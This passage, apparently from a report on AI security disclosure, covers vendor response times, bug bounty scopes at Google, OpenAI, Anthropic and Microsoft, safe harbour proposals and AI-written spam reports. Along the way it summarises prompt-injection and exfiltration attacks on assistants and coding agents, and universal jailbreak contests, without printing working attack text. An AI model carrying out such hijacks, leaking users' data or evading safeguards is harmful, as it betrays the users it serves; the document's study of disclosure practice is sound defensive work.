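The person doing triage has to see the attack work. An injection that succeeds one time in five will probably fail on that person's first try, even though an attacker could use it to hijack many users. A finder can deal with this by sending a more reliable version, as Zvika Babo did when reporting ZombieAgent, an attack that stole data through ChatGPT's connectors. According to Radware, Bugcrowd asked for more details within two hours. Babo sent them the next day, added a stronger version with a 100% success rate two days after that, and received confirmation a day later.

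Vendors may also underrate a flaw until they see the full attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* describes a flaw that Rehberger reported in January 2024. Microsoft first rated it low severity, then reconsidered when he showed that the full exploit chain could steal login codes.

Models also invent data, which older software rarely did. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a report that ChatGPT had leaked other people's health and personal data. A model can make up a convincing patient record, so whoever handles such a report has to work out whether the record belongs to a real person. Uzonyi calls this the "Hallucination–Breach Ambiguity Problem". Bugcrowd gave the report its highest priority only after it was reopened, and it is now marked as fixed. A tester can sometimes avoid the ambiguity by planting a random string in a second account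 and showing that it appears in the first, since a model is very unlikely to guess it.

Because an assistant runs on the vendor's servers, a fix reaches every user at once. That makes publishing a flaw after the fix safer than it is for installed software, which many people are slow to update. Before the fix, users can do little except stop using the feature. In December 2023 the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors, published a notice about a jailbreak that made ChatGPT discuss the subjects of a picture against OpenAI's rules. The notice, *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023), follows the standard form for software flaws. It gives a severity score of 6.5 and credits the finder, Demeng Chen, but lists no CVE number. The only remedy it offers is to restrict use of the application. OpenAI had replied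 that flaws of this type fell outside its bounty rules and that it would pass the report on.

Outsiders also have trouble checking a fix made on a vendor's servers. They can compare the old and new versions of an installed program, but with a hosted one they can usually only try the old attack again. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger could see only part of Microsoft's fix to Bing Chat and had the same trouble with ChatGPT. If a model's behaviour varies, the old attack may also fail by chance while the flaw remains.

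A fix may also leave the cause in place. Microsoft's Azure AI Playground, a site for trying out models, had the same image leak as Bing Chat. As far as Rehberger could tell, Microsoft fixed it by inserting a space between the brackets of the image notation, so the page no longer treated it as an image (Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*). Data could no longer leak that way, but a model could still follow instructions in hostile text.

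### How long the vendors took

Finders usually publish the dates of their reports, so their waits can be compared.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, image leak | 12 July 2023 | By 26 July 2023 | 14 |
| Azure AI Playground, image leak | 24 July 2023 | 13 September 2023 | 51 |
| Bing Chat, image leak | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | 68 |
| ChatGPT, ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | 3 September 2025 | 77 |
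| ChatGPT, ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 |
| ChatGPT, image leak | 9 April 2023 | By 21 December 2023, in part | 256 |

ShadowLeak was an earlier attack by Radware that also took data out through OpenAI's servers. Five of the six answers from vendors came within the usual 90 days. Readers can't use the table to rank the companies, because it covers only a few flaws whose finders chose to publish, and some of the dates are when the vendor told the finder about a fix.

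The repair may take only a small part of the time a researcher waits. Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent four days after the first report, and the fix came 77 days later. In that time, Radware had to ask OpenAI's support staff what was happening, and Bugcrowd then contacted OpenAI again. Thirty-nine days after the Azure leak was reported, Microsoft recorded that it was developing a fix, which it finished 12 days later.

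The image leak in ChatGPT took about eight months for a different reason. OpenAI's decision on the report was "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*, so for much of that time no fix was planned. Eight months is also a generous count, because the new check that Willison (2023) welcomed on 21 December covered only the website and still let some images through. Counting to the stricter rule of August 2025 would give more than two years.

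Fixes can also be short-lived. Babo reported ZombieAgent 23 days after OpenAI told Radware that it had fixed ShadowLeak, and the new attack got around a restriction that OpenAI had added to stop earlier attacks.

### When the vendor does not answer

In December 2024 Tenable found that a web page could plant and steal ChatGPT's memories, and it asked OpenAI for a security contact. According to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, OpenAI referred Tenable to Bugcrowd three times, even after Tenable had said it could not use that platform. An OpenAI employee then confirmed that Tenable was writing to the right address, and Tenable sent the full report on 30 December. OpenAI added another person to the conversation four days later. Tenable asked for news six times between 12 January and 16 March, and the timeline shows no reply. Tenable published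 its findings before the flaw was fixed.

Rehberger went public in December 2023, after OpenAI closed his report on "The Thief", the data-stealing GPT, and did not answer two follow-up questions. According to Embrace The Red, he published because of that silence. Collins wrote in *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw* that OpenAI had not responded at all, but it had turned down Rehberger's reports on both the image leak and the GPT. A vendor that has called a reported behavior a feature has little ethical basis for asking the finder to keep it secret.

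If a vendor stays silent, the main argument for publishing is that users can then protect themselves, for instance by switching off memory or disconnecting a mailbox. Keeping the flaw secret may not protect them, because other people may already know about it. Three people found the same flaw in GitHub Copilot within weeks of each other, and the attacker in the Cline case had filed a hostile issue before Adnan Khan published anything. Publicity also seems to speed up fixes. Slack patched its assistant on the day PromptArmor's post appeared, and OpenAI began checking image addresses soon after Rehberger's article. The articles probably prompted these changes, though the timing does not prove it.

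One argument against publishing a prompt injection attack before the vendor fixes it is that the attack takes little skill to copy. Exploiting a memory error takes some knowledge even with a description in hand, but anyone can paste a paragraph into an email. Users of a hosted product also have no update to install while they wait for a fix. Public pressure can push a vendor into a narrow fix, such as blocking the published wording, that a new version of the attack will get past. Some vendors that say nothing are working on a fix.

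Finders can reduce the risk by describing the danger without publishing the working attack text. In its notice, Tenable explains that hostile blog comments could reach a user's memories, but it does not print the comment. This seems the best course when a vendor is silent because it tells users which feature to avoid, though a skilled attacker will still learn something from it.

### Sixty-seven reports about email agents

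Wu and colleagues reported the problem to 67 vendors after their fake mail errors hijacked every email application they tested. Four of the vendors make frameworks for building agents, and 63 make applications. All four framework makers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the application makers (29%) did. The 22 acknowledgements led to 16 CVE numbers. The flaws were still open when the paper appeared, though vendors were reviewing or fixing some of them.

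Fifty of the 63 applications had both an official website or similar page and a public history of releases, and 41 had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, so the low response can't be put down simply to abandoned hobby projects. Some vendors may not have responded because the flaw is hard to fix. The applications forward and delete mail because their users want them to, so there is no faulty line of code to correct, and the one defence that stopped every attack required new software.

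The researchers left out the vendors' names, the CVE numbers and the finished attack emails because the flaws were still unfixed. This gives only partial protection, since the paper names the four frameworks in its experiments and reports that all four makers acknowledged the problem. Its appendix also prints the instructions that made a model write such emails, so an attacker could produce new ones. The omissions also prevent someone who uses one of the 63 applications from looking up whether it has a CVE number.

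### What the public record leaves out

A CVE number normally lets a company check whether it is running a vulnerable version, but a company using hosted software has no version to check. Vendors also number AI flaws inconsistently. Microsoft assigned a number to EchoLeak, which it fixed on its own servers. AWS decided against assigning one for Amazon Q, although programmers install that tool on their own computers. SalesBleed has no number either. The count of CVEs is therefore a poor measure of how many AI flaws people have found.

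The entries that do exist may not mention a model. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories that GitHub published in its database between January 2025 and January 2026 and that referred to language models or related tools. An advisory lists the affected package, its versions, the severity and one or more codes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software error.

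The researchers found no new kind of programming error specific to language models. Among 99 different codes for types of error, the most common was code injection, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and the unsafe loading of untrusted data, with 22 each. About four in five of the flaws already had a fix when the researchers gathered the data, a far better record than that of the email agents.

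No field in an advisory shows whether a model played any part. To find out, the researchers had to read the documentation of all 133 affected packages. They judged that 84 existed to run or manage language models, 16 were supporting tools, and 33 had nothing essential to do with them. Two of them then read 100 advisories, chosen at random from the first two groups, and labelled each with the risks on OWASP's list:

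- 44 involved the supply chain, meaning weak or compromised components that others build on.
- 20 involved excessive agency, meaning that a model had more power than was safe.
- 18 involved prompt injection.

Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label, and ten of those had both prompt injection and excessive agency. In one of the ten, an attacker's text could influence what a model passed to a tool, and the tool ran it as a command. A programmer who reads only "command injection" in an entry would rightly clean the tool's input, but might not realize that the input could come from a stranger through the model. Microsoft's notice about the settings flaw in Copilot also left this out.

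The finding that AI flaws are ordinary errors depends partly on what the database includes. It covers packages published and maintained in numbered versions. ZombieAgent and SalesBleed happened inside hosted services, so they would have no entry there, and neither attack resulted from a single conventional coding error. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that they left out flaws disclosed through other channels. Their result holds for the open-source components of AI products, but it is much weaker evidence about assistants as a whole.

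### How academics give notice

Academic jailbreak researchers follow a looser custom. They commonly tell the laboratories before posting a preprint, include an ethics statement, and often release their code. Zou and colleagues shared their results on gibberish suffixes with the companies whose closed models they had attacked, then published the program that generates the suffixes. PAIR and TAP also have public code, which let Wu and colleagues test all three methods on email agents. Greshake and colleagues had done much the same with indirect prompt injection.

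Researchers who report adversarial suffixes to a vendor rarely wait for a repair before publishing. A company can quickly block the suffixes printed in a paper, but the program that generated them will produce more, and 90 days is not long enough to retrain every model against attacks nobody has found yet. Releasing the code lets others check the success rates and test defences against the same attack, but it also gives the attack to anyone who wants it. The release is easier to defend when the attack makes a model write text it should have refused to write than when it gives access to somebody's mailbox.

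Ethics statements mostly cover how the researchers ran the tests. Wu and colleagues used their own accounts, made-up emails and recipients they controlled, so no real person's mail was at risk. Vendors set similar rules for bug hunters in advance. A tester who comes across a stranger's data is supposed to stop, report it and delete any copies.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues gathered the experiences of people who test AI systems and found that they disagreed widely on whether to warn companies before publishing and whether to release prompts at all. Some researchers shared sensitive results only with close contacts, so others could not repeat the work. The sample was informal and left out anyone whom the uncertainty had already deterred from testing.

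### Safe harbour

Testing a product can break its terms of service. When Longpre and colleagues wrote about this, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others forbade much of what a jailbreak researcher does, and a company could respond by closing the researcher's account or suing. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing work.

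In the United States, a company could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers access to computers without permission, or under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In its dispute with *The New York Times*, OpenAI had already argued that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking.

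A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take action against people who test its products in good faith and follow its rules. Several AI companies had safe harbours in 2024, but these mostly covered conventional security problems such as breaking into accounts. Someone who got a chatbot to write hate speech for research usually had no such protection. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

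The proposal combines a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would treat good-faith testing as authorised, waive the terms that forbid it, and bring no claim under either law. Under the technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an open appeals process, and restore any account it had suspended wrongly. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers, so that companies did not choose only friendly ones. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for the agreed period, and respect privacy.

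Criminals might call themselves researchers to claim protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what a person had done, so someone who misused a flaw, or never reported it, could not claim it. That test works for lawsuits, which come afterwards, but it is harder to apply when suspending accounts, because a company may have to decide within minutes whether a stream of forbidden requests is research. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest vetting researchers in advance.

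OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover some model safety research after it saw an early draft. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the US Copyright Office recognised the gap in legal protection for AI research but did not grant an exemption to close it. Security researchers have an exemption under section 1201, but people who test a model for other purposes, such as bias, may still be liable.

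In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for others, announced a standard safe harbour for AI testing that its customers can adopt. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the safe harbour builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 policy, which advises prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. A safe harbour is narrower than that policy, since HackerOne defines it as ruling out legal action only by the organisation that offers it.

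### One report for many recipients

A finder with legal protection still needs to know where to send the report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing channels. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most identified the model only by name. Developers also wanted to know its version and whether the person had used it through a website, an app or another company's product.

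The researchers also found little evidence that developers tell competitors about a reported flaw, even when the competitors' models probably share it. A finder who wants to warn every developer has to fill in each one's form separately.

FLARE-AI is an open-source attempt at a single form for reporting AI flaws. Following a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, it accepts every kind of flaw, whether or not the flaw has caused harm. It first asks whether harm has happened, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to possess as evidence. The answers determine the later questions, only six of which are compulsory. The finder can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, in a format that their software can read.

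The designers had security researchers test prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. The designers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also acknowledge that sending details of an unrepaired flaw to many places could let attackers get hold of them.

A bug hunter could object that none of this is necessary, because an assistant that sends a user's mail to a stranger has caused an ordinary data breach, which security teams already know how to handle. Some of the evidence supports this. Microsoft and Anthropic fixed EchoLeak and the Claude Code leak through their usual processes, and the advisories on GitHub mostly describe familiar errors with fixes. The CERT Coordination Center, the US agency CISA and MITRE, which coordinate reports about ordinary software, have also begun to accept reports of AI flaws.

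The objection is weaker when many products share a flaw or when nobody's data is at stake. When a suffix works on several companies' models, no single company is responsible for it, and a report about biased or dangerous answers does not fit a form for identifying faulty code. A shared form would give researchers a way to report these cases. It would also have saved Rehberger from reporting the same image leak separately to five companies, though each could still have rejected the report.

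## What vendors pay for: hijacked agents in scope, most jailbreaks out

Whether a vendor pays for a report it accepts depends on the scope of its bug bounty. Since 2023, the big AI companies have written scopes that mostly reward attacks on other people's accounts. A bug hunter can earn thousands of dollars for making an assistant forward a stranger's mail, but can usually only send feedback about getting the same assistant to write forbidden text.

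### Google asks whose account changed

Google extended its existing bounty to AI products in October 2023, with a list of attacks marked in or out of scope (Google, 2023). A prompt injection qualifies if the victim cannot see it and it changes something in the victim's account, or if it reaches a tool whose output decides something that directly affects users. Extracting a product's hidden prompt counts only when the prompt contains sensitive information. Producing harmful or false content "in your own session", such as through a jailbreak, does not count.

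Google applied the same test to attacks on the model itself. A hunter who poisons training data, or finds an input that reliably triggers planted behaviour, gets paid only if the result changes a victim's account or data. Google also refused to pay for harm that was already possible by other means, such as getting the model to answer a dangerous question when the answer is online. Most jailbreaks therefore don't qualify, because they affect nobody else's account and often produce text that a search engine would find.

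In October 2025 Google moved these rules into a separate AI programme. It covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or similar system is integral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The highest base reward is $20,000, which multipliers can raise to $30,000. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, changing a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in flagship products, such as Search, Gemini and Gmail, and up to $15,000 in standard ones, such as the coding agent Jules. Leaking sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier and $10,000 in lesser products.

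Google's reward programme excludes prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment issues, although most attacks that would change a victim's account through an assistant begin with a prompt injection. The exclusion makes sense if it covers only content. Typing instructions that make Gemini ignore its own would then earn nothing, but showing that a stranger's email can make Gemini leak the user's files would qualify, because data leaks are in scope even when a prompt injection causes them.

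Google told researchers that a bounty was not "the right format" for problems with content. A bounty is meant to bring vulnerabilities directly to the company and reward researchers quickly, whereas each Google AI product has a feedback function for bad output. A report about bad output is useful only if it includes the model's version and the surrounding conversation, which a product can collect automatically. That is a fair practical reason to use the feedback function, but researchers aren't paid for reports they make there.

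Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI reports until then, give another reason. They distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often "inherent to product features". Google would keep such a feature and add protections against large-scale misuse.

Google's payments for AI flaws are modest by its own standards. By October 2025 it had paid about $430,000 for them since it began accepting such reports in 2023. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* puts its payments across all programmes at over $17 million for 2025 alone. An invitation-only event for AI flaws in Tokyo in April 2025 brought more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in payments, which is nearly all of the $430,000 if that total includes the event. The Tokyo reports earned about $5,700 each on average, compared with about $12,300 at an event on Google's cloud products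 two months later.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI had long considered attacks on its models a poor fit for a bug bounty, but on 25 March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause real harm without meeting its definition of a security vulnerability. OpenAI (2026) lists hijacked agents first. To qualify, an attacker's text must make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information at least 50% of the time.

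OpenAI's programme pays up to $7,500, half of Google's maximum for flaws that leak data. To earn a reward, researchers must report a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend remedies, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The programme runs on Bugcrowd and covers products including the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex and ChatGPT's connectors.

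The 50% rule spares triage staff from chasing unreliable attacks, but whether an attack qualifies depends heavily on how many times they try it. If they run an attack ten times and require at least five successes, one with a true success rate of 50% would fail 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would pass 15% of the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify the number of tries.

A hunter whose attack works three times in ten now has a reason to keep improving it before reporting it to OpenAI, while users remain exposed. If OpenAI scaled its payments to an attack's reliability, it would learn of such attacks sooner, but its staff would have more reports to check.

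Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are getting a model to be rude or to repeat easily found information. But the company runs private campaigns for particular harms, and has invited researchers to look for dangerous biological content in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Few jailbreaks would meet the second condition, because the usual fix is more training rather than a single repair.

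### When a jailbreak is worth $25,000

Anthropic's public bounty also leaves out jailbreaks. Its policy, published on HackerOne in May 2026, covers the company's code and infrastructure and directs reports of jailbreaks and harmful content to an email address. But Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks through separate programmes, mostly by invitation.

These programmes look for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. Anthropic announced the first in 2024, giving priority to cybersecurity and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's argument that a jailbreak affects only the attacker's own session is weak for these subjects, because a weapon harms people outside that session.

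Anthropic wanted to test its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check for forbidden content. According to its *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules. The rules would allow college chemistry homework but not help with making certain banned chemicals. The first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

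Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty for breaking a prototype, a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants could use any technique to make the model answer ten forbidden questions. An attack counted as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying.

This test borrows the fixed list of requests from academic jailbreak research but sets a stricter standard for success. A method that worked on nine questions out of ten would have a 90% attack success rate in a paper, and would not have counted as a universal jailbreak here. The stricter standard suits the danger, since someone trying to build a weapon needs help with every step.

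HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports on a larger contest with eight levels. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, and four teams shared $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, and another did so with a jailbreak that was borderline universal. The other two teams needed several jailbreaks.

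In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). That is more than Google's highest base reward for hijacking an assistant. Unlike most jailbreak research, the program let Anthropic define in advance what counted as a failure and use each one to improve its product.

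### Microsoft's price list

Microsoft prices a flaw by type, severity and the quality of the report. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Copilot, offers between $250 and $30,000. The maximum awards for a critical flaw and a high-quality report show what the company values:

| Type of flaw | Maximum award |
|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 |
| Command injection | $20,000 |
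| Information disclosure | $12,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 |

Prompt injection belongs in the lowest-paying of these categories. Microsoft's severity scale for AI systems lists it under inference manipulation and rates it critical if it takes another user's data without any action by that user. But a report that fits several categories earns the highest award among them, so a hunter can earn more by showing what data the hijacked assistant disclosed, and more still by showing that it ran the attacker's code. A vague report of a critical code injection earns $10,000, a third of the award for a good one.

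Microsoft normally pays nothing for injections that affect only the attacker, for leaked system prompts, or for a model that only simulates running code. Researchers report content problems through a separate option on the reporting form. Microsoft sends people who find a flaw in an OpenAI model to OpenAI.

Microsoft launched the programme on 12 October 2023, two weeks before Google published its criteria. Microsoft raised the awards in November 2024 and began accepting moderate-severity flaws the following February. The bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that EchoLeak attacked, was open only to participants in a live hacking event, from 17 February to 18 March 2026. Reports outside a programme's scope may still earn an award under the company's general policy.

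| Vendor | Hijacking someone else's assistant | Jailbreaks | Highest published reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | In scope if it changes or leaks a victim's data | Out | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| OpenAI | In scope if it works at least half the time | Out, apart from private campaigns | $7,500 in the safety programme |
| Anthropic | Public bounty covers flaws in code and infrastructure | Out of the public bounty; paid for separately if universal | $25,000 for a universal jailbreak |
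| Microsoft | In scope if it harms a user other than the attacker | Content problems out | $30,000 |

### What 264 vendors accept

The four companies are among the most active in this area. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) gives a wider view and covers the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. The researchers, at the University of Edinburgh, took the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and included makers of models, chat applications, coding assistants and data science tools.

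They found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI in their policies. Model makers did best, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a channel, while 68% of the data science platforms lacked a channel.

Piao and colleagues then went through the 48 policies that mentioned AI and counted how often each type of problem was in or out of scope. These are some of the counts:

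| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Faulty authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

This pattern matches the big vendors' rules. Companies accept a report when they can describe the damage in terms that security teams already use, and often decline it when the problem is what a model wrote. But only ten policies, from fewer than 4% of the companies in the sample, accept prompt injection, and most of the other companies don't say whether they do.

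Companies often gave the same reasons for exclusion. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said that nobody could reliably reproduce the problem, four called the risk low, and two said they could not patch it. Google added in its policies that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

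Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" ones explain how to report AI problems, though eight of those, including OpenAI at the time, offered only an unpaid side channel. The 115 "silent" ones have a reporting channel but no AI rules. Of the 103 "restrictive" ones, seven refuse AI reports outright and the rest have no reporting channel. Silent companies may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor's policy did not mention them, but the company had fixed one in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code.

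Only 33 bounty programs published prices for AI flaws. Twenty used the same prices as for other flaws. Of the 13 with separate prices, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No company's top AI reward exceeded its top reward for a conventional flaw. Vendors therefore do not seem to undervalue AI flaws as a class, but they are selective about which ones they pay for.

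The researchers also used archived copies to trace 205 AI-related changes in the policies of 46 companies. The earliest came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. Seven companies made changes in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. Companies typically began by saying which products were in scope and settled rewards and types of flaw later. Asana's early entry is doubtful because the paper dates its acceptance of prompt injection to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another, and both dates are more than two years before Willison coined the term.

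To see whether the policies matched real incidents, the researchers took 320 involving these companies from the AI Incident Database. Discrimination and toxic content (26%) and misinformation (15%) together made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. The researchers also classified papers from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found that the papers, like the policies, concentrated on technical attacks.

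Vendors' policies tended to lag behind research. In 2016, academics published an attack that copied a model, and the first vendors to put such attacks in scope, Google and Microsoft, did so in 2023. The lag was much shorter for prompt injection, which Google accepted 13 months after the attack was named.

The comparison is skewed because journalists are more likely to report an offensive chatbot than a quietly repaired data leak, and security conferences favour technical attacks. A study of machine learning conferences, where much jailbreak research appears, might have found more interest in harmful content. Piao and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They could see only public rules, and ten of the bounties were private. Their data end in August 2025 and so exclude Google's separate AI programme and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which moved OpenAI out of the side-channel group.

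Even so, the study is the best evidence that the large vendors are not alone in their preference. Piao and colleagues offer two interpretations of it. The first is that if someone's data leaks, the cause hardly matters, and existing rules already cover the leak. The second is that some vendors say they cannot directly fix certain flaws in their models, which suggests that they are selling products with flaws they do not expect to remove. Both interpretations hold, and known-issue exclusions apply to the flaws that vendors say they cannot fix.

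### Paying nothing for a known issue

Bounties usually reward only the first person to report a flaw, and Google's 2023 criteria also excluded any issue the company already knew about. For an ordinary bug, this saves the vendor from paying twice while it works on a fix. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so the same issue could stay excluded for years.

Google's Antigravity, a coding editor released in November 2025, became a test case for the rule within days. Google had built it on code licensed from Windsurf for about $2.4 billion, and Rehberger had reported flaws in Windsurf that May. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* shows that several of those flaws were still present in Antigravity. Hidden text could make the agent run a downloaded program, and the agent could leak a programmer's secret keys through a web address or an image.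 It also called MCP tools without asking the user first.

After researchers began sending in reports, Google published a list of known issues for Antigravity. In the list, which Willison quoted on Hacker News, Google acknowledges that the agent "can be influenced to run malicious commands" and that nothing enforces its caution with sensitive files. Data theft and code execution through the browser agent were on the list, so they were ineligible for a reward, although Google was working on fixes (Willison, 2025). PromptArmor had found that an online guide with hidden instructions could make Antigravity steal credentials, and its *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes Google's approach as a disclaimer.

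Google had good reasons for the list, which warned users about the danger before a fix existed and spared hunters from writing up a flaw that dozens of others had found. But the people best able to find a worse version of the flaw no longer earn anything for looking. The vendor also has less control over publication, since a hunter who expects no reward and finds the flaw already listed has little reason to wait. Rehberger published about a week after Antigravity's release, though he left out the working attack text.

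Reports continued, and in one case the list invited them. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) notes that Google wanted to hear about commands that ran even when the user had turned automatic execution off. That exception makes sense, because the user has then been promised protection. In April 2026, CyberScoop reported that Pillar Security had combined prompt injection with Antigravity's ability to create files, and could run code on a user's machine. Google patched the flaw. Security firms have a business reason to keep looking, but independent hunters who live on rewards may well have gone elsewhere.

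Other vendors have similar exclusions. Microsoft normally does not pay for flaw patterns if it is investigating "broad mitigations" for them. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a general fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt. It still welcomed reports of them but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates. It also asks finders not to publish without its written permission, so a hunter could earn nothing and still have to wait to publish. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads only to a warning in the documentation.

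These exclusions would do less harm with an end date. If a vendor had to fix a listed issue or resume paying for reports of it after, say, six months, it could not permanently keep flaws it would rather not fix on the list.

### Reports written by AI

Language models also strained bounty programs by making it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. A report written in minutes can take hours to check. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ended their bounty after a flood of such reports. Months earlier, curl's maintainer had warned that even reducing the reward would deter some highly skilled researchers.

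Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, list the barriers that bounty platforms and vendors have put up:

- Bugcrowd, which had cited a 334% rise in its queue over three weeks, announced permanent bans in March 2026 for people who mass-submit weak reports.
- GitHub began to demand a working demonstration of every flaw in May 2026.
- Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they have earned a first reward.
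- Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam.
- The Node.js programme on HackerOne blocks newcomers without a record of valid reports.

Anthropic's policy requires a working proof of concept and lets the company close theoretical reports written by AI. Google's open-source programme now asks for stronger evidence in some categories, such as a fix the project has already accepted, according to Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*.

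Oyama and colleagues ask whether such barriers help the vendors. In their economic model, honest researchers and criminals race to find the same severe flaw. A researcher takes part only if the expected gain covers the cost of taking part, so the number of researchers n settles where

π(n) = c

Here π(n) is each researcher's expected gain when n of them compete, and c is the cost that the rules impose. A higher c leaves fewer researchers. Criminals never file reports, so they pay nothing and win the race more often. The vendor's cost is

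expected damage + rewards + β × total search effort

where β measures the burden of handling reports. In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. Total search effort falls by about 60%, slightly less than the number of researchers, because those who stay search harder. If reports cost nothing to handle, the vendor's costs rise from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units. At β = 0.2 the two effects nearly cancel, and the published figures imply that the rules begin to pay off at about 0.21.

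The break-even point is higher for vendors with more to lose from a break-in, so a company whose assistant reads millions of mailboxes should be slower to raise barriers than the owner of a small website. An important weakness of the model is that it assumes reports increase with the effort of expert researchers, when the flood of reports comes from people who hardly search at all. It therefore can't represent rules that stop only those people, which would save the vendor work without losing anyone useful.

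Some of the barriers affect capable people. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but triage staff closed the reports without a reward because they wanted proof that would have required using the keys. Bug hunters who study AI assistants can provide proof more easily, since they can attack their own test accounts. But the rules that favour a good record are harder on them, and would have put Riley Goodside, who had no security background, at the back of the queue.

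A hunter's reputation may also affect whether a report is accepted. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 9,942 public HackerOne reports, including 1,400 that reviewers had rejected. They compared pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes and found that hunters with higher reputations fared better in borderline cases.

Vendors also could not simply hand triage to a language model when the study was done. GPT-5 recognised only about 28% of the rejected reports in the test set, and DeepSeek recognised 44%. Later models may do better, but many of the mistakes involved plausible-looking reports that were outside the vendor's scope. Zheng and colleagues improved the results by giving the models a list of reviewers' reasons for rejecting reports.

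## Where the work is published and who gets the credit

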